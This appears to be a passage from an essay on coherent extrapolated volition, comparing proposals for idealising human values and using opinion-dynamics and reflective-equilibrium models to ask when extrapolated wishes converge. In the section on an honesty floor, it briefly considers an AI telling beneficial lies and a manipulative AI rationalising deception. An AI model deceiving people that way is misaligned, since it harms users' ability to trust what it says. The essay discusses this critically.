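Yudkowsky's extrapolation avoids the problem by assuming that the AI can see inside Fred's mind. In the story about Steve, the AI can tell that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, whatever Fred says about protecting people. Christiano's proposal uses a model of the person that reproduces wants and mistakes without distinguishing them, and it trusts the person to remove the mistakes by thinking. This works only if long reflection corrects more errors than it introduces, and if the final statement is what the person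 really values. QACI places the same trust in Ruth, and also relies on her notes.

### Finding values inside a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI tries to define what it means for a brain to have a particular belief or value, something Yudkowsky's story takes for granted. According to *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, the project assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. With these, an AI first works out which decision algorithm a brain is running, and hence the structure of its thoughts. It then has to determine what those thoughts are about.

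Ku wrote the proposal as computer code. The code matches brain models to the decision algorithms they implement, then maps each brain to the values of its "rational self". It expresses these values in terms of events in the world, for example by linking a person's concept of pain to the events it refers to. Without this link, an AI couldn't act on the concept because it couldn't tell which events count as pain.

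Looking inside the brain rules out many bad explanations of behaviour. If Fred had a planner that searched for the worst action, his brain activity should show some trace of that search. But more than one algorithm could describe the same activity, so MetaEthical.AI still needs a rule for choosing between descriptions. That rule takes the place of much of the common sense we use when we watch Fred reach for a box.

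A person's thoughts may also fail to correspond to anything in the world. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy, but no event matches that description. An AI could conclude that his hope has no content, or that he really hopes to stop hating people. Yudkowsky clearly prefers the second interpretation. But it requires deciding which parts of a confused idea to keep, and someone else might keep the part about energy.

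In a comment on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI*, one reader prefers Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. The reader also doubts that a person's most basic norms determine their moral views, since those views depend so much on their surroundings and on what earns them status. Many people may be in social circles that reward them for never changing their minds, and they may sincerely want their present views frozen. If the AI respects this wish, it can't extrapolate their views very far. If it overrides the wish, it needs either a reason they would accept or a theory of rationality that doesn't depend on what they accept.

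This is also a problem for CEV, but CEV at least has a condition about growing up with others, whereas MetaEthical.AI starts from adult brains as they are.

| Condition | Christiano's deliberation | QACI | MetaEthical.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew more | What the person can find out in the environment | What fits in the notes or follows from them | A complete causal model of the world |
| Thought faster | Centuries of reflection with a computer | Many short turns, each starting afresh | The values of a "rational self" |
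| Were more the people we wished we were | If the person chooses to change | If an answer sets up some process of change | Through the person's own deeper norms |
| Had grown up farther together | If the person creates a society | If an answer sets one up | No counterpart |

### How good an estimate would be enough?

No one can give an AI unlimited computing power or a complete model of anybody's brain, so it would have to work with estimates. Yudkowsky expected this, and imagined an AI that was 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition. The AI might be unable to predict what any particular person would conclude, but still have enough information about humanity to give emergency first aid.

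Large numbers make the total easier to predict. Suppose each of a million people has an independent 80% chance of coming to oppose harsh prisons. The AI can't be sure about Ruth, but the total will almost certainly be within a fifth of a percentage point of 80%. However, the mistakes that matter may not be independent. If the AI overestimates how strongly people react to the figures on burglars, it will make the same mistake about nearly everybody. If it estimates 80% when each person's true chance is 70%, the true total will be about 70%, and adding another million people will only make the AI more confident in its wrong estimate.

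Yudkowsky wanted the AI to avoid using very detailed models of people, because such a model might itself count as a person. But he worried that limiting the detail could bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from starting. It might also prevent predictions about particular moral questions, including which simulations count as people.

It is also hard to define a good estimate. Suppose Ruth's idealised self would write a thousand words about punishment. One prediction gets two hundred of the words wrong but states the same view. Another gets only one word wrong, but it leaves out the "not" in "burglars do not deserve to suffer". The second is much closer if we count wrong words. To prefer the first, we need a measure of which differences matter morally, and we wanted Ruth's extrapolated volition partly because we had no such measure. We could instead compare what the AI would do under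 each prediction, but then we would have to say how bad each wrong action was. Yudkowsky hoped to make the estimate a matter of "simple fact", but even if there is a simple fact about what Ruth's idealised self would write, there might not be one about how close a prediction is to it.

### Estimates from language models

A language model trained on millions of people's arguments might seem a natural tool for such estimates. You could describe Ruth to it, give it the evidence about prisons, and ask what she would think after a year of reflection. *Positive Alignment*, by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, describes several research projects that could help. A system called Delphi is designed to predict people's moral judgements, although it learned from a fairly homogeneous group. A test called MoReBench measures how consistently and openly a model reasons about moral problems under five ethical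 theories, rather than whether it reaches a single correct answer. Other researchers have used models to simulate people with many different viewpoints.

Delphi can learn to predict the judgements people make about a case today, but there is no record of the reflective judgements they would make after fifty years of growing up. The closest data would come from people who changed their minds, for instance at a deliberative poll. You could give a model each participant's opinions from before the weekend of discussion and have it predict their opinions afterwards.

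Overall accuracy alone would be a poor way to score such a test. Suppose 20 of 100 participants change their minds. A model that predicts no change for anyone is right 80% of the time. A model that correctly identifies 10 of the 20 who change, but wrongly predicts a change for 5 who don't, is right 85% of the time. That small difference hardly reflects the second model's ability to identify half of the people who change. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict how people change their minds over a weekend.

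Language models may also make people's values appear to agree more than they do. Laukkonen and colleagues report evidence that leading models are far more homogeneous than human populations. For example, real people's views on a question might range from 1 to 9, while a model's versions of the same people range only from 4 to 6. An AI that extrapolated the simulated people might then act on coherence that exists only because the model makes everyone sound alike. This may be the most serious danger in using today's language models for CEV, because the error makes the AI more likely to act.

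Some developers already have models judge their own answers against written principles. This resembles extrapolation a little, since the model applies a principle to cases its writers never considered. But Laukkonen and colleagues point out that when two principles conflict, the model becomes a "black-box moral arbiter". If honesty conflicts with kindness, for example, we get a verdict without knowing whether the people who wrote the principles would have reached it. The model also doesn't have to change as a person does when they think a conflict through.

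Instead of simulating Ruth, we could ask her better questions. In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan discuss asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. This applies the condition "knew more" to a single belief, and Fred could answer such a question about the boxes without anyone opening them. Kazeev and Phan consider this a real improvement on asking people which answer they like, but only a partial one, because people's existing beliefs can distort their replies. The stubborn Fred who won't discuss box B is an extreme example. Kazeev and Phan also want AI systems to learn what people would prefer given accurate information about consequences, using forecasts that we can later check against what happens.

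An assistant could approximate the wish to be a better person in a similarly modest way. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that it could use its memory to distinguish a user's impulses from the user's long-term projects and considered values. Suppose Ruth has told her assistant that she wants to be less spiteful, and she later asks it to help her write a cruel letter to a burglar's mother. The assistant could remind her of what she said before it writes anything. It doesn't need to model thirty years of her life, and she can tell it that she has changed her mind. In Yudkowsky's terms, it stays at short distance, so it could not discover anything that would take Ruth years to understand.

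### Two proposals that ask for less

Kazeev and Phan, like CEV's proponents, are suspicious of people's present preferences, but they don't want an AI to rely on extrapolated ones. They propose a "floor" that no preference can override. It requires an AI to try to solve the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above this floor, the AI should adapt to the many differences between people that outside evidence doesn't settle, such as how much weight to give to the family or the individual.

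They justify the floor by arguing that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. They compare these to John Rawls's primary goods, such as liberty and income, which people want whatever their other goals are. The floor therefore doesn't depend on a theory of what humanity ultimately values. Developers could check whether an AI meets the floor by, for example, testing its forecasts or comparing the confidence it expresses with its internal probabilities.

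Kazeev and Phan's proposal differs most clearly from CEV when a lie would do good. People often hold flattering illusions about their abilities and prospects, and these can keep them motivated. A patient who overestimates a treatment may be more likely to finish it. If idealised humanity approved of lies that encouraged such beliefs, an AI guided by CEV would tell them. Under Kazeev and Phan's proposal, the AI could choose its emphasis and timing, as a tactful doctor does, but it could not say anything it believed to be false, whatever idealised humanity wanted.

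Their justification looks weakest here. If honesty belongs in the floor because it serves almost any goal, that reason seems not to apply when a lie would better serve the goals everyone would have on full reflection. They could answer that an AI's estimate of what idealised people would approve of is likely to be wrong, and that a manipulative AI would find it very convenient to believe that such people would approve of being deceived. That is a strong reason to distrust the estimate and forbid lying in practice, but it leaves open whether the extrapolated wish should take precedence if we really knew it.

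The floor is also a short list that somebody wrote, which Yudkowsky would have disliked. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a particular tradition, and they want developers to publish it and let others challenge it. They answer the charge of cultural bias by saying that each item has a standard outside people's preferences. This is convincing for accuracy but less so for lawfulness. You can measure whether a state applies its rules predictably, but you can't learn from that how much predictability is worth when the rules are unjust. The floor would also settle very little for Ruth. It would make sure that she heard the true figures on burglars who leave harsh prisons, but she would still have to decide what burglars deserve.

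Laukkonen and colleagues depart from CEV in a different way. They want AI to help people flourish, which for them includes health, relationships, purpose and good character, but they don't assume that extrapolating human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. They focus on the AI systems people use now, and on many developers, communities and users with different aims, rather than on one superintelligence that shapes the future. They think each person or community should be able to decide what its AI promotes, and that many institutions should share oversight of it.

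This avoids much of what makes CEV hard to define, because nobody has to simulate fifty years, choose one brain to represent the species, or prove that everyone's wishes would agree. But it still requires some idealisation. An assistant that helps Ruth act on her considered values has to distinguish them from her moods, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues try to limit the harm from such mistakes by having her authorise the guidance, so that the AI doesn't choose her higher goals for her. Her consent is worth more if she understood the alternatives when she gave it, which brings back a limited version of the "knew more" condition.

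Consent also works best for choices that affect only the person who gives it. Ruth can authorise an assistant to make her less spiteful, and one of the burglars can authorise a different assistant to help him give up stealing. Ruth and the burglar may both flourish and still want different things, and neither assistant has any authority to decide how harsh the country's prisons should be.

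## When do models of people influencing one another reach agreement?

Ruth and the burglar could both improve with the help of their own assistants and still disagree about prisons. The condition that we "had grown up farther together" would add years of contact between them. To predict the effect of that contact, we need a model of how people change each other's minds. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers have built some exact ones, though not to study CEV. The people in these models are extremely simple, often just a number that changes, but all the assumptions are explicit, so we can see which ones produce agreement.

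### Agreeing about facts

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" about the probability of an event if they meet three conditions. They must start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either learns anything. They must revise these probabilities using Bayes' rule. And their current probabilities for the event must be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that the two probabilities must then be equal.

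Common knowledge requires more than knowing what the other person thinks. Suppose someone draws a card from a pack numbered 1 to 9. Fred learns only whether it is in 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9, and Steve learns only whether it is in 1 to 4, in 5 to 8 or is the 9. Both know these rules. The card is the 1. Asked how likely it is to be a 3 or a 4, Fred says 1/3 and Steve says 1/2. Each could have worked out the other's answer beforehand, so they know that they disagree. But Steve can't be sure that Fred knows Steve's answer. For all Steve knows, the card is the 4, in which case Fred would have to consider the 5 and the 6, for which Steve would answer 0.

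Fred and Steve can reach agreement by repeating their answers. When Steve says 1/2, he reveals that the card is no higher than 4. If it were the 4, Fred would now know this and change his answer to 1. Fred says 1/3 again, so Steve rules out the 4 and also says 1/3. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges lead to agreement in fewer steps than the number of different things the two people might have learned, which is six here. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that even a weaker form of common knowledge rules out substantial disagreement.

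Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of a common prior. *The Complexity of Agreement* replies that if two people's priors differ because of their different experiences, we can treat them as having started with the same prior and then learned different things.

This reply is reasonable for beliefs, but it doesn't extend to what people want. Ingrid's childhood may have given her evidence about crime, which she can share with Omar. It may also have made her care more about safety, but telling him so gives him no evidence that he should too. Applying Aumann's theorem to values, by assigning a probability to a claim such as "burglars deserve to suffer", would require that there be a fact about what burglars deserve and that people have the same prior about it.

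### Taking the average

Another family of models applies to any opinion you can put on a scale, including an opinion about what matters. In the version that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's:

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Here x(t) is the list of opinions after t rounds, and each row of the table W contains the weights one person gives to everyone, including themselves. The weights are never negative, and each row adds up to 1.

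Suppose Fred is at 0.2 and Steve is at 0.8 on a scale of how much a village should spend on its feast. If each gives equal weight to both opinions, they meet at 0.5 after one round. If Fred still weights them equally but Steve gives his own opinion a weight of 0.9 and Fred's 0.1, Fred moves to 0.5 and Steve to 0.74. The next round takes them to 0.62 and 0.716, and they eventually settle at 0.7. They agree in both cases, but the weights determine what they agree on.

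*Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) states that a group reaches consensus, whatever opinions its members start with, if and only if after some number of rounds at least one person's original opinion has some weight in everyone's current opinion. That person can influence people they never meet, through others. The condition fails if, for example, each half of a village listens only to its own members.

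This condition is so easy to meet that agreement is the normal result. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, working on similar models, wondered what one would have to assume to get the two opposed camps we find in real communities.

In *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner used repeated averaging to describe how people *should* reach agreement. They took the weights to measure how much people respect each other's judgement. Suppose Fred has heard all of Steve's arguments and still gives Steve's judgement some weight. If Fred then refuses to change his view at all, he is acting as if Steve's judgement were worthless. To be consistent, he should average his view with Steve's, and keep doing so as long as they differ.

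This is persuasive when people are estimating something. Hegselmann and Krause give the example of experts whom the UN asks to agree on the size of the world's population. If you respect the other experts, their estimates are evidence about the number. It is less persuasive when Fred wants to save the goats and Steve wants to keep the feast. Fred can respect Steve's judgement about how to run a village without thinking that he himself ought to care less about goats. He would have a reason to move towards Steve's view if he thought Steve was better at noticing what matters, but someone who rejects moral facts may not think there is anything like that to notice.

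### Four people and one threshold

People often ignore opinions that are too far from their own. In the model Hegselmann and Krause studied, each person averages their own opinion only with those within a certain distance of it, giving each equal weight.

As a hypothetical example, four people differ about how much strangers' interests should count compared with those of their own families. On a scale from 0 to 1, they start at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. We can trace their views under two ranges, 0.25 and 0.45.

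| Round | Range of 0.25 | Range of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.367, 0.633, 0.8 |
| 2 | No change | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 |
| 3 | No change | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

With the smaller range, the two lowest people listen only to each other and meet at 0.2, while the two highest meet at 0.8. The pairs are then 0.6 apart and never influence each other. With the larger range, the person at 0.3 also listens to the one at 0.7 and moves to (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.367. The person at 0.7 moves down by the same amount. The people at the two extremes are still too far apart to influence each other, but they follow the people in the middle, and everybody is at 0.5 by the third round.

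The people started with the same opinions both times, so the modeller's choice of range determined whether they agreed. Hegselmann and Krause report that a group of four reaches consensus exactly when no gap between neighbouring opinions is larger than the range. The largest gap here is 0.4, so everyone would agree at a range of 0.4, but at 0.39 the group would split into two permanent camps.

The result also depends on the scale used to score opinions. Suppose we rescored the same opinions so that 0.3 became 0.4 and 0.7 became 0.6. Nobody would have changed their mind, but a range of 0.35 would now produce consensus instead of two camps. We can measure the gap between two estimates of a population's size in number of people, but the distance between two moral views has no such natural unit.

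A range of 0.25 splits our group of four, but a larger group can reach consensus at the same range. Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people with random starting opinions. In single runs, 38 different opinions remained at a range of 0.01, two camps remained at 0.15, and everyone agreed at 0.25. With 625 people, there are enough in the middle to carry influence from one side to the other. This is mildly encouraging for CEV, since somebody among billions of people probably holds almost any intermediate view. But the people in the middle can be drawn away. People at the extremes have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards and form clusters, which then attract the people between them. If the clusters form too far apart, the group splits permanently.

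So far everyone has listened equally far in both directions. Suppose instead that our four people listen to anyone up to 0.45 above them but only 0.15 below them, perhaps because they find generosity inspiring and selfishness off-putting. They agree on about 0.79. If the two limits are swapped, they agree on about 0.21. An AI extrapolating people's wishes could build the upward bias into its models of them. The modelled people would then agree on something kind because the designer had chosen that outcome.

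The more extreme people's views are, the more they may listen to their own side. When Hegselmann and Krause added this bias to a group that would otherwise have agreed, a mild bias only delayed consensus. A stronger bias split the group into two camps, which moved further apart as the bias grew.

### Keeping some of your first opinion

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed DeGroot's model so that people remain partly attached to their original opinions. Person i's next opinion is

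xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t),

where gᵢ is the strength of the attachment and the sum is the weighted average from DeGroot's model. Suppose all four people give each other equal weight, with no limit on range. If g is 0, they all reach 0.5 after one round. If g is 0.5, they end at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and stay there however long they talk.

Hegselmann and Krause explain that in a well-connected group, people with any attachment to their initial opinions reach consensus only if they already agreed at the start. They cite an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people begin at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third person never moves, and he would bring the other three to 75 if they had no attachment to their own initial opinions.

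More time together doesn't always overcome stubbornness, even in people with no permanent attachment to their first opinion. Hegselmann and Krause imagine someone who listens to a companion a little less each round, while the companion never listens to him at all. If he gives the companion's opinion a weight of 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, he eventually comes to share it. If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, he never gets more than halfway there. So to predict whether people will agree, we need to know how quickly they stop listening as well as how long they talk.

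For CEV, the difficulty is deciding which attachments to keep. Someone may cling to his first opinion out of vanity and wish he could admit mistakes more easily. But Fred may be attached to sparing the goats because he cares about them. If the AI set g to 0 for everyone, it would get agreement by deleting some of the values it was supposed to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's condition about the people we wished we were could help, since it would weaken only the attachments Fred wanted to lose.

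### Adjusting principles and judgements

The people in these averaging models have no reasons for their opinions. Philosophers have built other models in which a person tries to reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting judgements and principles until they fit together.

In the model of Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a person accepts some sentences about a topic, and fixed rules of inference connect the sentences. The person then looks for a theory, a small set of principles that implies many of the accepted sentences. Each combination of theory and accepted sentences gets a score:

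Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F

A measures how well the theory accounts for the person's current commitments, S measures how much the theory implies for its size, and F measures how closely he has kept to the commitments he started with. He finds the best theory for his commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops.

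However, he may have more than one. In one of their examples, a person begins by accepting five sentences. Two principles that can't both be true each imply three of these sentences and contradict one. The resulting theories score equally well, so the computer picks one at random. The weights in the formula also affect the result, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method, the topic or the person should determine them. If Ruth gave more weight to faithfulness, she would keep more of her original views about burglars.

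Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested whether such a process brings different people together by running it on 13,000 randomly generated topics. Each topic had seven sentences and their negations, connected by five to eight arguments. Two imaginary people started from different random commitments on each topic, giving 26,000 starting points. Freivogel used weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and counted only the best possible outcomes, in which the theory implied everything the person accepted and nothing else.

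Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such equilibrium, and 10,440 of these, or about three-quarters, led to only one. On 2,444 topics, both people had only one equilibrium, and they had the same one on 648 of these topics, or about 27%.

Reflection made people's views more compatible, meaning that they could be combined without contradiction. At the start, 7% of pairs were compatible, compared with 31% of pairs of equilibria. But two people can be compatible because one has no opinion on something the other cares about. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

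The improvement depended on how much people valued a simple, powerful theory. When this preference had a weight of 0.55, 57% of the final pairs were compatible, compared with 23% at a weight of 0.10. This is a problem for anyone hoping to learn about shared values this way, because a preference for simple theories can produce agreement by leading people to drop judgements that don't fit.

Freivogel also tested the objection that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For each of 30 topics, he tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments. Typically, about 870 of these sets led to an equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different equilibria between them. Reflection therefore eliminated many positions, but for every sentence on every topic, some starting sets led to accepting it and others led to denying it.

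Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, got a bleaker result with a model in which people consider cases one at a time. Each of ten people has a rule that covers a central case and those sufficiently similar to it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, choose a new central case or change how similar other cases must be to the central one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that everyone would reach an equilibrium, but when the ten started with different rules, they typically reached close to ten different equilibria.

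Starting with the same rule helped, but the simulated people still diverged, especially when they had more intuitions. They converged well only when they also shared things like the order of the cases, a view about which features mattered most, and a way of resolving conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that agreement may show that people have had similar histories, rather than anything about the subject they were considering. They suspect that real communities agree largely because their members influence each other, which neither their simulations nor Freivogel's included.

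These simulations use random sentences and intuitions, so we can't use them to estimate how often people would agree. Real people begin with far more in common than Freivogel's imaginary pairs, and real moral arguments may be better than random ones. But the simulations show that careful reasoners can meet a plausible standard of reflection and still disagree, even when they start with the same principle.

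### What growing up together would have to specify

From the same starting opinions, our four people ended in two camps at 0.2 and 0.8, agreed on 0.5, 0.79 or 0.21, or stayed spread between 0.3 and 0.7. We could predict the outcome only if the condition about growing up together specified who meets whom, how much weight they give each other and whether this changes over time. It would also have to specify how different a view can be before people stop listening to it, and how firmly they hold their first opinions. If people reason about cases as well as influencing each other, the order of the cases matters too.

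Researchers could estimate some of these quantities by experiment, and they have used Friedkin and Johnsen's model to measure how susceptible people are to influence. But an AI would learn from such estimates how people listen to one another now, and they probably give too much weight to people who are rich, handsome or loud. To leave out such influences, the AI would need a standard for how much attention each person deserves.

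Even if the AI could predict that everyone would agree, this would not show that their shared view was better. Suppose Steve listens to nobody, and everybody else gives his opinion a little weight. In DeGroot's model, they all end up with Steve's opinion, whether he is kind or cruel. A million people who agree because they have all followed Steve provide no more support for his view than he did on his own.

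Perfectly rational people can also agree before they have learned everything they could from each other. Suppose Fred and Steve each toss a coin and look only at their own. Each thinks the probability that the coins match is 1/2. They agree as soon as they say so, and Aumann's theorem doesn't require them to say any more, but they could find out whether the coins match by showing them to each other.

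An AI could check how much of an agreement was due to influence by repeating the extrapolation without Steve, or with a Steve who wanted the opposite. If everyone adopted whatever view he started with, their agreement would reflect his place in the group. If they reached the same view under most reasonable assumptions about who influences whom, we would have better evidence that it came from something in them. It could still be a prejudice they all started with, which averaging wouldn't remove, because in these models people who already agree never change their views.

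## What should happen where extrapolated values do not agree?

When the four people in the last model stayed partly attached to their first opinions, their opinions settled at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, however long they talked. An AI that predicted a result like this for humanity would still have to decide what to do. Yudkowsky gave some rules for this case. Others have since suggested ways for people who disagree to bargain, or to live together without agreeing.

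### Acting only where wishes cohere

Under Yudkowsky's main rule, the AI acts on a wish only if many extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it, with little self-contradiction ("muddle") or unpredictability ("spread"), and no others strongly disagree. Otherwise it leaves the choice open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone wants not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people want many different pizza toppings, so it should not choose toppings for them.

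In coherent extrapolated volition, a muddled 60% could lose to a determined 10%, because the strength and clarity of people's wishes count as well as their numbers. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but we can invent one to show how this could happen. It multiplies the share of people on each side by the strength and clarity of their wish, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 60% have a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5, they score 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. If the 10% have a strength of 0.9 and a clarity of 1, they score 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09 and win.

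If the majority's clarity rises to 0.8, the majority scores 0.096 and narrowly beats the minority's 0.09. But Yudkowsky wants opposition to count for more than support, and if we double the weight of opposition, the minority scores 0.18 and wins again. The result depends on numbers he never supplied, and on a way of comparing how strongly different people want things.

He counts a wish as stronger if it has stronger emotions or a "more settled philosophy" behind it. This helps people whom a half-hearted majority would badly hurt, but it also helps fanatics, who tend to have both strong emotions and a settled philosophy.

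The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity has a hundred possible futures, ruling out one leaves ninety-nine, while steering humanity into one rules out all the others, so it makes sense to require much more agreement for steering. Yudkowsky would also let future selves give warnings even when they are too distant to give instructions.

However, people can describe the same act as preventing harm, which would need less agreement, or as steering humanity towards a particular future, which would need more. Yudkowsky, for example, dislikes the present "background rule" that everyone ages and dies. Suppose 85% of people want to end involuntary ageing and 10% strongly object. We could describe ending it as preventing deaths or as steering humanity into a world without ageing. If the objections are strong enough to make the AI wait, people who want to end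 involuntary ageing will continue to die in the meantime.

Yudkowsky soon doubted that these rules belonged in the initial dynamic, because requiring compromise could make the programmers' first attempt permanent. He thought a side that won decisively enough might need the power to rewrite the procedure entirely. But that power could also remove a minority's protection when it matters most, as humanity chooses what replaces CEV.

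### Stopping and trying again

If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely". It must not force an answer.

He does allow it to try more than one plausible definition of "want", under five conditions. The search must look only for coherence, not for a result that somebody likes. It must cover few definitions, and it must accept one that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The definition itself must not force people's wishes to agree. Finally, a "Last Judge", a person appointed by the programmers, must check that the answer makes sense.

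The programmers might also stop CEV if they found its result unacceptable. Yudkowsky would then let them try something else, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. Even the second try would therefore no longer be based on what actual human beings want. He suggests a limit of three tries, and calls flipping through solutions for one you especially like "gerrymandering". Choosing one of three results gives the programmers log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing one of sixteen would give them 4.

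Arbital gives another reason to distrust repeated attempts. If a project tried a dozen definitions, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. For example, if each bad definition has a 10% chance of looking fine by luck, the chance that at least one does is 27% after three tries (1 − 0.9³) and 72% after twelve (1 − 0.9¹²).

Arbital expresses more confidence than the 2004 essay that something will cohere. It says that if an algorithm found no coherent sense in which people want to survive, that would be a reason to suspect the programmers had chosen a silly definition of volition. This seems right about survival, but it tests the definition against an answer we already believe, and a programmer who was equally sure about God or liberty could do the same.

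Sometimes the AI can't leave a disagreement alone. If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, Arbital suggests bringing one they both like. Failing that, you could find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin or something similar to decide who gets the kind they like. This works for juice because neither person cares very much.

### A parliament of delegates

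For conflicts that people do care about, Arbital refers to the idea of a parliament. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed it for a single person unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person follows their decision. Someone who gave 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism would mostly live selfishly. But they might give part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would concede other issues in exchange for this.

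Under ordinary majority voting, the egoist delegates would never have to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery would choose the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The person takes whichever option gets the most votes, but the delegates don't know this. Newberry and Ord later developed a formal version based on "proportional chances voting" in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021).

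In CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of theories. Arbital argues that vegans would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. In a world with a superintelligence, most people would probably gain little from hurting animals, so a small group could win by using most of its influence on this issue.

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, points out that the imaginary lottery also gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. If talks fail, each delegate expects a random person to become dictator. Suppose 1% of people would then impose an outcome worth −100 to everyone else, while the other 99% would produce one worth +1. For the 99%, the lottery is worth

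0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01.

They would therefore choose any deal they value above −0.01 over the lottery, including one they value at 0 in which the 1% control all the resources. If the worst outcome were −10,000, the lottery would be worth −99.01, and they would accept a guaranteed outcome of −99 instead. An AI that could invent worse and worse punishments could make them accept almost any deal.

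In Cederborg's version, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the greatest possible punishment. The heretics' delegates agree to a lesser but still horrific punishment to avoid a small chance that a lottery would impose the greatest one. The heretics could easily outvote the fanatics, and the lottery never takes place, but the rules make the heretics' delegates bargain as if it would.

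Yudkowsky accepted this in a 2023 note on Arbital and called it more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who would not reliably notice the problem, potentially including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Removing the lottery would bring back the original problem, because a bare majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. It might work better to change what happens when no deal is reached. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies bargaining theory to the parliament, and in that theory a deal generally depends on what each side would get without one. If the AI did nothing when talks failed, the fanatics could no longer use the lottery as a threat. But people who were already rich and powerful would then lose little without a deal, so they could hold out for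 more.

Cederborg would instead limit which preferences count. A preference about Steve would count only if it expressed concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish him would then have no effect. Cederborg thinks every AI that does what a group wants needs some such change, because otherwise billions of strangers decide which preferences about Steve it adopts.

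This is a good answer to the fanatics if we can tell what counts as concern for someone's well-being. A fanatic may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. We could say he is wrong about souls, but the AI would then need a view about well-being that didn't come from him. The rule also protects only the people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, so it would not protect beings whom somebody later creates in order to torture.

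Yudkowsky considered a more individualistic design, in which the AI gave each person their own wish. He objected that it could never be undone, because separate individual volitions could not rewrite the rules that connect them, whereas a collective procedure could decide to become an individual one. Cederborg's rule is less rigid, because Steve could approve of other people's preferences about him. But a single person could still block a change to the rules if it required everyone's approval.

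### Checking for a selfish majority

A parliament might also fail to protect a minority from the selfish majority that Yudkowsky feared. Arbital imagines that 90% of people would endorse a world where they had rights but could own artificial beings as slaves. They would enjoy this so much that even strong objections from the other 10% would not outweigh it. Arbital suggests a check in three stages:

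1. The AI extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, and their volition votes yes or no on the result. If it votes yes, the AI acts on everyone's volition.
2. If the contributors' volition votes no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors' volition votes on this result too.
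3. If it votes no again, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors can't make detailed changes. Arbital's proposal would also remove their thoughts about whether a later stage might suit them better, so that they judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow. It would remove everyone else's worries about the check too, so that people can't adjust their wishes to pass it.

The justification for the second stage is a kind of poetic justice. If someone complains that the project has excluded the ruthless part of him, the contributors can reply that this part would have done the same to them. This is a fair reply to him, but it doesn't show that the contributors are good judges. Contributors as selfish as everyone else would approve the slavery, and if the contributors were al-Qaeda's programmers, they might reject a future just for being irreligious.

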